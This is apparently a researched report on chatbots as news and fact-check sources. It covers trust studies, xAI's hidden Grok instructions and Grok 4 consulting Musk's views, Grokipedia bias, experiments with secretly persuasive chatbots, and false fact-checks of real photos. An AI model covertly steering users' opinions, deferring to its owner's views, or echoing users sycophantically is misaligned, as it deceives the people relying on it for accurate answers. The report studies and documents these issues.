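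Citations can also make people trust a chatbot's answers more, even when the citations are random. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, where people asked a chatbot questions and got answers with no citations, one or five. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* that people were less likely to verify an answer that cited highly credible sources. Reminders to verify did not help, and neither did the warning icon in the health experiment. Not verifying is risky because the pages a chatbot cites often don't support its answer.

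People's reports of opening links don't match what participants did in the quiz. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of people in 27 countries said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% used chatbots for news at all, which implies that roughly four in ten of those users say they do this. They were more likely than search engine users to give verification as a reason. But in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from links the chatbot supplied. People reading news may behave differently from people answering quiz questions for a few pence each, but they may also overestimate how often they check.

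Users' satisfaction is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), some people talked to a model that argued for a conspiracy theory and others to a model that argued against one. The first group rated their model as more informative and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

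### When people know whose chatbot it is

People do not seem to trust a fact-check less just because a machine wrote it. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared reactions to posts marked false by either an AI or a human fact-checker. According to Penn State, participants assumed that AI was objective and accurate but lacked human judgement. The two beliefs roughly cancelled out, which may be why earlier studies disagreed about which kind of fact-checker people trust more.

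People who distrust journalists may be more open to fact-checks from AI if they believe machines are objective. On the LSE USAPP blog (2025), the researcher Isolde Hegemann describes an experiment in which Republicans saw invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. The posts came with different kinds of fact-check or none. She concludes that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with such posts.

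That advantage may shrink if people come to see chatbots as partisan. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the view of most academic economists while staying truthful. Among participants who received no warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less.

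The warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34% to 22%. People who read it wrote longer messages and argued more, so they weren't ignoring the chatbot. The warning worked on supporters of both parties, with no significant difference between them.

This may help explain the split over Grok. Musk's politics are well known, so a user who sees the name Grok may not need a warning. Perplexity has no comparably famous owner. But the experiment used ChatGPT and economic arguments, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

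The chatbots that He and colleagues tested had a political slant too, but it made little difference to trust. One used left-leaning news sources and was instructed to reflect a left-wing outlook, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Most participants noticed the slant, yet both versions changed their trust in headlines. The political distance between user and chatbot mattered only for true headlines that were also politically distant from the user. For example, when a true headline was good for Democrats, a conservative's trust in it rose less with a chatbot that seemed far to the left than with one that seemed more moderate.

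These results are compatible if people react more strongly to an explicit claim that a chatbot is biased against their side than to signs of bias in its sources. Even with the strongest warning, though, ChatGPT still changed people's opinions 72% as much as it did without a warning.

Partisanship may matter more when people choose a chatbot than after they read its answer. In the second study by He and colleagues, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Liberals and conservatives would then tend to get their facts from different selections of sources, even if everyone remained open to correction.

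Political balance also helps human fact-checkers win trust. JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, describes a study by Martel and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans both preferred experts to ordinary people as fact-checkers. But they trusted a panel of ordinary people at least as much as experts if the panel was large and represented the political groups equally, and its members had consulted one another.

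### What people say about their trust

Surveys give very different figures for trust in AI, largely because they ask different people about different products. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else. Good experiences may build trust, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to start using them.

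People trust AI summaries in search engines somewhat more. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which surveyed about 12,000 people in six countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, found that 50% of those who had come across AI answers in search results trusted them. Many respondents said they check such answers, especially on health or politics. In YouGov's *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?*, a poll of 2,001 British adults in February 2025, 42% found the summaries trustworthy and 35% did not. In the same poll, 38% wanted to see fewer summaries and 18% wanted to see more.

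BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), based on a survey of 2,000 British people aged 16 to 75, found that just over a third trust AI to produce accurate summaries. The share was "almost half" among those under 35, according to the BBC's announcement. Some participants in the accompanying focus groups assumed that machines make fewer mistakes than people. One man over 55 said he would expect AI to give the right answer "no matter what".

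More people approve of checking AI answers than expect to do it. In the same survey, 64% agreed that it is important to watch out for errors in AI content, but only 38% said they would question the information in an AI summary. Ipsos counted only quick, "instinctive" agreement, aiming to capture what people feel rather than what they think they should answer.

People react strongly when told about the errors. Among respondents, 84% said a factual mistake would have a major impact on their trust in a summary, and 76% said the same of a wrongly attributed source. After learning that AI summaries may contain mistakes, 45% said they would be less likely to ask AI about the news. These are predictions about their own behaviour, and in the BBC and Ipsos focus groups some people went back to skimming when a later summary looked clean and named familiar outlets. The experiments also suggest that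 most users would not have found the mistakes themselves.

Some people also hold news organisations responsible for mistakes that AI makes with their work. In the survey, 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be responsible for errors in AI-generated news, and 23% said that news providers should take responsibility for content associated with their name. But when asked who is to blame for an error, 13% chose news providers, 20% chose the technology and 18% chose the companies behind it.

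The BBC has an interest in this finding, as it did in its study of AI answers, and the figures suggest that most people do not primarily blame the outlet. Still, a publisher can lose some readers' trust when its name appears next to an invented quote. One woman in the focus groups said that seeing the BBC linked to a faulty summary almost made her disbelieve the sources the summary listed.

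## Could the owner of a chatbot change what the public believes?

To influence the public through a chatbot, its owner would have to change the answers, and the new answers would have to change people's minds. Most of the evidence about changing answers comes from Grok. Elon Musk has often publicly complained about its answers and promised to fix them, and outsiders could read many of the instructions xAI gave it.

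### Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, X users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Someone who asked Grok who spread misinformation on X could still have got an answer with sources, but none that said Musk or Trump did. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Its co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

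On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Musk, who grew up there, has made this claim before, and a South African court has rejected it. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and monitor its answers around the clock. Even if Musk wanted neither change, xAI's explanations imply that one employee could alter what Grok told everyone.

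Musk intervened in other cases. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would fix the answer by morning. WBUR (2025) reported that Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", which matches Musk's view. In June, he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. PolitiFact found many falsehoods among the replies, such as a claim that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real. xAI may not have used any of these replies, but outsiders can't inspect training data as easily as a published prompt.

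In early July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. One user then reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) describes this example in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* and notes that nobody outside xAI knew whether Musk was behind the new instructions.

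On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions for Grok to "tell it like it is", match the tone of the post it was answering and reply "just like a human". According to xAI, these instructions made Grok repeat extremist views from the thread. The company said it had identified them by removing parts of the system to see what changed. The update ran for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

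The explanation is plausible, because an instruction to match a user's tone encourages sycophancy. But the explanation relies on xAI's own tests, and other accounts give the newer instruction about politically incorrect claims as the cause.

Grok 4, released the same week, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. When asked to choose a side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in one word, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, but it didn't do this when asked about the best type of mango. Nothing in the system prompt told Grok to look up Musk's views. The programmer Simon Willison's best guess was that the model could identify Musk as the owner of the company that made it and so used his views to guide its answers, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). An owner's views can therefore affect a chatbot's answers without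 anyone ordering it.

xAI added a comment to the prompt saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself. Two days later came the instruction to rely on independent analysis.

### How far did Grok's answers move?

The New York Times tested how these instructions affected Grok's answers to 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters put the questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts that xAI had published at different times, and compared the answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method.

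By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData, a website about statistics and charts.

One of the questions was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok replied that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt from 6 July, it replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Between those dates, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for answering that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, which several studies support.

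At least 21 of the 41 answers moved to the right and about 14 moved to the left. A split like this would not be unusual if the new prompts had moved answers in either direction at random, so the totals are weak evidence of an overall shift to the right. A version for businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is better evidence that the prompts mattered.

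An owner's politics do not automatically determine a chatbot's verdicts. The answers that moved left suggest that a system prompt gives only imprecise control, since Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke" and presumably did not want more left-wing answers about abortion. Grok's replies to users have also included the claim that Musk "spreads lies", and its fact-checks on X have faulted Republicans' posts more often than Democrats'.

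Most of the Times' questions were about opinions, but Grok's answers on scientific facts have changed too. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler said that Grok 3 promoted fringe views that earlier versions had not. When a reporter asked about the change, Grok attributed it to xAI's efforts to make it politically neutral. That answer isn't good evidence of xAI's intentions, because a chatbot can't reliably report why its maker changed it. Grok's answers changed again after version 3, which had shifted its answers on abortion towards the views of both liberal and conservative users. Version 4.3 did so only for conservatives.

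### Grokipedia and the chatbots that cite it

An owner can also influence other companies' chatbots by publishing pages that those chatbots use as sources. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, and Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia.

Koch and Posztos compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians in November 2026. For each sentence, a language model estimated how likely it was that the sentence's author supported conservatives, and how likely that they supported liberals. A biography's "lean" is the average difference between the two estimates, with higher numbers meaning more conservative. Nine in ten Republicans had a more conservative biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with only about half of Democrats.

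For 1,022 of the politicians, the researchers also had an ideology score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). As this score rose, the lean rose about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia (0.437 per unit, compared with 0.210). The gap between the two encyclopedias is roughly

Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

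Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum without favouring a party. But the formula also includes a constant shift to the right, so a conservative with a score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, while a liberal with a score of −0.5 moves only 0.05 to the left. This shift could reflect a conservative lean in Grokipedia, a liberal lean in Wikipedia, or some of each.

Grokipedia does not seem to give extra help to politicians Musk supported. The study covered 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political fund, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000. Their biographies moved 0.172 to the right, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference could easily be due to chance. With so few politicians, the test can rule out a large effect but not a small one.

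The method can't distinguish taking sides from describing someone's positions. In a sentence about an Ohio abortion law, Grokipedia calls Governor Mike DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and Wikipedia does not. That phrase alone raised the estimated chance that the author supports conservatives from almost zero to almost 100%, although it may be accurate.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked more directly whether articles were neutral. Four AI models, including Grok, rated 1,394 pairs of articles about government members from around the world. They rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 30% of the time. Grok itself rated Grokipedia slightly more biased than Wikipedia.

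Both encyclopedias tended to describe politicians favourably. Grokipedia was especially favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. It was less favourable to politicians from parties that support gay rights, while Wikipedia was more favourable to them. A party's ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's favourability ratings but only 6% in Wikipedia's.

The AI judges differed greatly in strictness. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%, and there were no human ratings to check them against. The judges' definition of neutrality also came from Wikipedia's own policy, but removing that definition from the instructions made little difference in a smaller test.

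Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This would explain the stretching, but it fits less well with Vlahos and colleagues' finding that Grok treated social liberals less favourably. Neither study shows that xAI told Grok to write this way.

By March 2026, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, according to the web analytics company Ahrefs, as reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). The same systems cited Wikipedia about 25 million times, roughly 70 times as often. Grokipedia is therefore a minor source, but someone who asks ChatGPT to check Grok's answer may occasionally get information that Grok wrote.

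Mistakes in Grokipedia can also persist. DiResta and Robertson found no sign that any article had changed between 24 April and early August 2026. The page on SpaceX still didn't mention that the company had gone public in June, although several users had suggested the correction. DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that an earlier version of her own entry falsely claimed her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets. While the review system is frozen, people with similar mistakes in their entries have no working way to correct them.

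### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the largest test of hidden persuasion in everyday use, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

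For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

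Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by one percentage point in the intended direction, with an uncertainty range from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more precise scale that combined three questions, the hidden persuasion had a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's opinions vary.)

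Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to discuss basic income. It mentioned the policy in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and added economic news and suggested topics to the app.

But rarity doesn't fully explain the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received a hidden argument was about 0.07 standard deviations, far below 0.36. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings saw more of these arguments but weren't persuaded more. A passing mention may be much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled 54 words in a typical hidden attempt and 212 in an open one.

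These results are reassuring about an owner who inserts a message into unrelated conversations, as happened with Grok in May 2025, but less so about fact-checking, because people who ask whether a claim is true have already raised the subject.

A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to that situation. Before the main test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some used a version instructed to present social media more positively, and others used a balanced one. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. The chatbot's slant therefore had about five times as much effect when people were discussing the subject as when the chatbot had to find a chance to bring it up.

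### Facts persuade, even when some are false

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which were told to argue for a particular position.

The chatbots were most persuasive when they gave many facts. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Adapting the arguments to information about the user added less than one percentage point. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), also linked persuasiveness to the number of checkable claims. When the researchers limited how much information the AI could give, it was no longer more persuasive than expert humans.

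Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use more facts lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 9 points on average, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

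False claims weren't necessarily more persuasive than true ones, though. Telling one model to make up information made its claims less accurate but did not make it significantly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found more support for the idea that inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims. A chatbot's owner therefore doesn't need to lie to persuade people. Accurate facts chosen to support one side might work about as well, and a fact-checker who looked only for false statements would miss the bias.

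Reading a 200-word message moved opinions by about seven points, compared with about ten for a conversation with the same model. This matters because many fact-checks on X are a single short reply. About 40% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained a month later.

How much influence an owner could have depends partly on the model, because some commercial models are more persuasive than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. They found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements and that Claude models were the most persuasive.

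### Which experiments resemble a skewed fact-check?

In the studies by Hackenburg and by Chen, chatbots had explicit instructions to persuade. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied people using a slanted chatbot to look something up, which is closer to fact-checking. The researchers randomly gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 and asked them to learn about unfamiliar political topics, such as a wildlife law from 1900. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion.

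In five of eight comparisons, opinions moved further towards the slanted chatbot's side than they did with the neutral one. Some of these changes went against the person's own party. For example, after talking to the conservative version, both Democrats and Republicans became less supportive of policies that liberals usually favour.

In another task, participants divided a city budget between four services and then discussed it with the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. The versions used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different values, such as safety or equality. About 54% of people given a slanted chatbot noticed the bias, but they did not seem to be influenced any less than those who missed it. The sample was too small to rule out that noticing the bias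 gave some protection, and the model is old.

The table compares the experiments with an ordinary fact-check, in which the user raises the subject and expects a neutral answer.

| Experiment | How the subject came up | What the chatbot did | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, hidden | The chatbot mentioned it in passing | Argued against the user's view | 0.03 standard deviations |
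| Velez and colleagues, open | The researchers chose it | Argued against the user's view at length | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | The researchers paid people to discuss it | Gave a positive view where another version was balanced | 0.17 standard deviations |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The researchers chose it | Argued for an assigned position | About 9 points out of 100 |
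| Fisher and colleagues, unfamiliar topics | The researchers chose it, and users asked their own questions | Gave slanted information | A significant shift in five of eight comparisons |

The experiments by Fisher and colleagues and the social media test most resemble a skewed fact-check, because people received slanted information on a subject they were asking about. The hidden persuasion test probably understates the effect of a skewed fact-check, and the open conversation probably overstates it. But all five measured opinions about policies or social questions, while a fact-check is meant to change what people believe happened.

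The experiment by He and colleagues is better evidence about factual beliefs, because a chatbot's wrong verdicts made people trust true headlines less. The chatbot's mistakes were accidental, but users would have no obvious way to tell them from deliberate ones.

The effect on the whole public also depends on how many people ask. Suppose half of the 8% of American adults who asked chatbots about the November 2026 midterms used the same one, and its owner used it to try to change their views on a ballot proposal. Moving support among these users by one percentage point would change support among all adults by 0.04 points, and moving it by 21 points would change it by 0.84 points. The larger change could decide a very close vote, but it assumes that every user has a long, openly persuasive conversation about a subject few people have firm views on.

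### Why a shared source matters

When many people rely on one source, its mistakes also become harder to notice. Suppose someone checks a claim with five sources, each of which is right 80% of the time, and believes the majority. If the sources make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five sources are right. The majority is right about 94% of the time, because the other sources usually outvote one that is wrong.

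If all five copy the same source, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 80% of the time. The same is true if only three of them copy it, because those three always form a majority. If two copy the same source and the other three are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

Copying also makes agreement misleading. If each source is wrong 20% of the time, five independent sources would all be wrong about the same claim only about three times in 10,000, but five copies of one source would all be wrong 20% of the time. A person who saw the copies agree would have no warning that they were wrong.

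Real sources are only partly independent. Newspapers use the same news agencies, and chatbots learn from similar text and often retrieve the same pages. But in Full Fact's tests, often only one model made a given mistake, so asking a second chatbot can help catch errors.

A skewed chatbot could mislead many people in the same direction, so its errors wouldn't cancel out across the public as random errors partly do. People who check its answers with friends won't discover the problem if their friends use the same chatbot.

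### What limits an owner's influence?

Competition between chatbots gives users other places to check. ChatGPT has far more American users than Grok, so xAI could not have reached most of the public through Grok alone. People also get news from many other sources, and very few say AI is their main source. Competition helps less if people choose chatbots that share their politics, as most participants did when given a choice in a study by He and colleagues.

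Users may also leave a chatbot that seems to be manipulating them. In the eight-week experiment, people whose chatbot had secret instructions found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they didn't send significantly fewer messages, perhaps because the researchers were paying them to take part.

X users found the February instruction by reading Grok's prompt, and the Times could recreate earlier versions of Grok because it had the old prompts. But a prompt is only one way to change a chatbot. Grok 4 searched for Musk's views without any instruction to do so, and xAI said that the July posts came from old instructions that a software update had brought back by mistake. Someone reading the current prompt might have missed both problems. The known incidents were either easy to notice in Grok's answers or visible in its prompt, so they don't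 show how often companies make subtler changes.

Distrust between parties also limits an owner's influence. Warning people that ChatGPT favoured the other party made it less persuasive, and Republicans and Democrats already react differently to fact-checks labelled as Grok's. An owner with well-known political views may therefore have most influence over people who already share those views.

Partisan distrust gives less protection on subjects that don't divide the parties. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because AI companies may have an interest in promoting it as a response to job losses. A user who would suspect Grok's answer about Trump might see no reason to suspect any chatbot's answer about basic income. Partisan distrust also applies to accurate answers, so a Democrat who ignores Grok because of Musk may reject its correct fact-checks too.

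## What harm and what benefit have been documented?

A wrong answer does harm only if somebody believes it or acts on it, and audits of chatbots' answers don't measure how often that happens. The best evidence of cause and effect comes from randomised trials, which compare similar people with and without a chatbot, though usually on tasks that researchers have invented. Doctors and reporters sometimes trace a real event back to a chatbot's answer, but we can learn little from one case about how common such events are. Statistics that changed as chatbots spread are weaker evidence, because something else may have caused the change. Some of the most serious worries, such as a chatbot swinging an election, are still predictions.

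### Good medical answers that didn't help

A trial led by the University of Oxford found that a chatbot capable of giving the right answer can still fail to help the person asking. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to handle as if they had come up at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

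The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and recommended the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users named one a third of the time, the control group would have done so about 47% of the time.

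The table shows how much of the models' knowledge was already missing from their conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one during a conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

One reason is that participants left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later.

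Participants also failed to use much of what the chatbots told them. About two-thirds of the conversations mentioned a relevant condition, but only about a third of the final answers did. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

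Small differences in wording could greatly change a chatbot's advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Someone who pastes a rumour into a chatbot has less to leave out than someone describing symptoms, so missing information is probably a smaller problem in ordinary fact-checking. Picking out the correct answer from whatever else the chatbot writes may be just as hard.

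The trial's two main limits are that participants were not ill and that they used models from 2024, which companies have since replaced. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher test scores wouldn't prove that they help people more. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while participants using it scored below 20%. Tests in which a language model played the patient also overstated how well the chatbots helped people. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time.

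The trial found no benefit over people's usual methods and some worse results, but it could not show that anyone was injured. Doctors in Seattle described an injury in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks.

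The man was certainly poisoned, but the chatbot's role is less clear. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. But bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received an accurate answer to a question that didn't mention food.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

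The best-known evidence of a benefit comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation, responding to each person's evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, roughly from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and was still that much lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true.

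This is stronger evidence than most experiments on fact-checks offer, because the participants already believed the theories and the researchers checked whether the change lasted. A later study by Boissin and colleagues, cited by Bobek and colleagues, found that such conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than any special trust in machines.

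The result applies best to old theories that many people have already investigated. A model can draw on decades of writing about the Moon landings, but it has no such record for a video posted that morning. The model tested also had instructions to persuade people that the theory was wrong, whereas an ordinary user who asks a leading question may get an answer that agrees with them.

The same method can also spread conspiracy theories. In their 2026 experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards did little to prevent the increase. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed it. The benefit found in 2024 therefore depends on what the chatbot is instructed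 to do.

In a study closer to everyday use, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had people research political issues either with a chatbot or by searching the web (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent.

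The political experiment shows that people can learn about as much from chatbots as from search engines. In the Oxford medical trial, which also compared chatbots mainly with web searches, chatbots did equally well or worse. The different tasks may explain this. The political experiment tested whether people had picked up facts, while participants in the medical trial had to apply facts to a particular case, which required them to work out what the chatbot needed to know.

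People's own reports of what they learned are much weaker evidence. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot designed to help voters generally agreed that they understood politics better afterwards, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. Daily chatbot users and people with a positive attitude to AI were more likely to report large gains, but they may have learned more or simply liked the chatbot more.

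### Governor Newsom's photographs

On 7 June 2025, President Trump sent 2,000 National Guard troops to Los Angeles, where people were protesting against immigration raids. Two days later, the San Francisco Chronicle published two photographs of troops sleeping on a crowded floor. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted them on X the same day and accused Trump of sending the troops without food, water or "a place to sleep".

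The photographs were real and Newsom had described them correctly. But an X user who called herself an open-source intelligence journalist asked ChatGPT about them and posted its reply. According to the fact-checking site Lead Stories, the reply was that the picture had first appeared on a US military website in August 2021, which would have made it a scene from the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Dirks, a NewsGuard analyst, identified her post as the apparent origin of the claim. Conservative accounts then accused Newsom of deception.

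Grok said in one reply that a reverse image search could not find the exact source of the images, and in another that they came from 2021. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* quotes a user who posted a screenshot of the first reply and told Newsom, "You're sharing fake photos." The user treated the failed search as proof, but failing to find a picture is not evidence that it is fake, especially on the day a newspaper first publishes it.

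By the next day, PolitiFact had rated the claim about Afghanistan "Pants on Fire", its lowest grade. Tuquero (2025), in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, reported that both chatbots had made the mistake.

This case is unusually well documented because reporters could trace a public accusation back to a chatbot's answer. They could not show how many people believed the accusation or whether Newsom lost any support because of it. Some of his opponents might have called the photographs fake without a chatbot's answer, and a few claimed that AI had generated them, which is not in either chatbot's reported answers. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, told The Hill that people tend to trust technology especially when it confirms what they want to believe. The chatbots seem to have supplied a specific date and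 place, which made the accusation look like the result of research.

Chatbots also corrected false claims during the same protests. Many of their answers accurately identified fake or miscaptioned pictures, according to The Hill's *Misinformation rages as protests roil Los Angeles*. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, describes two examples. When Senator Ted Cruz of Texas posted footage of violence, Grok replied that it probably dated from May 2020. Grok also traced a photo of a pile of bricks, supposedly left for the protesters, to a Malaysian building supplier. Nobody has measured whether these corrections changed more minds than the mistake about Newsom did, and successful corrections are rarely reported in the news.

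### One mistake passed between two AI systems

Cruz was involved in another case four months later, after the television channel MSNBC showed footage of a large protest against Trump in October 2025. An AI program drafted a Community Note that wrongly dated the footage to 2017. X never approved the note for display, so only some users could see it. But people shared screenshots, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that Cruz based a post on them and later deleted it. Other people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation.

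Grok made the same mistake, telling users that "multiple fact-checks" had dated the video to 2017, although there were none. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, published by That's Nonsense, reports that the note Grok referred to was only this draft, which gave no evidence for the date. Two days later, Grok gave the right year.

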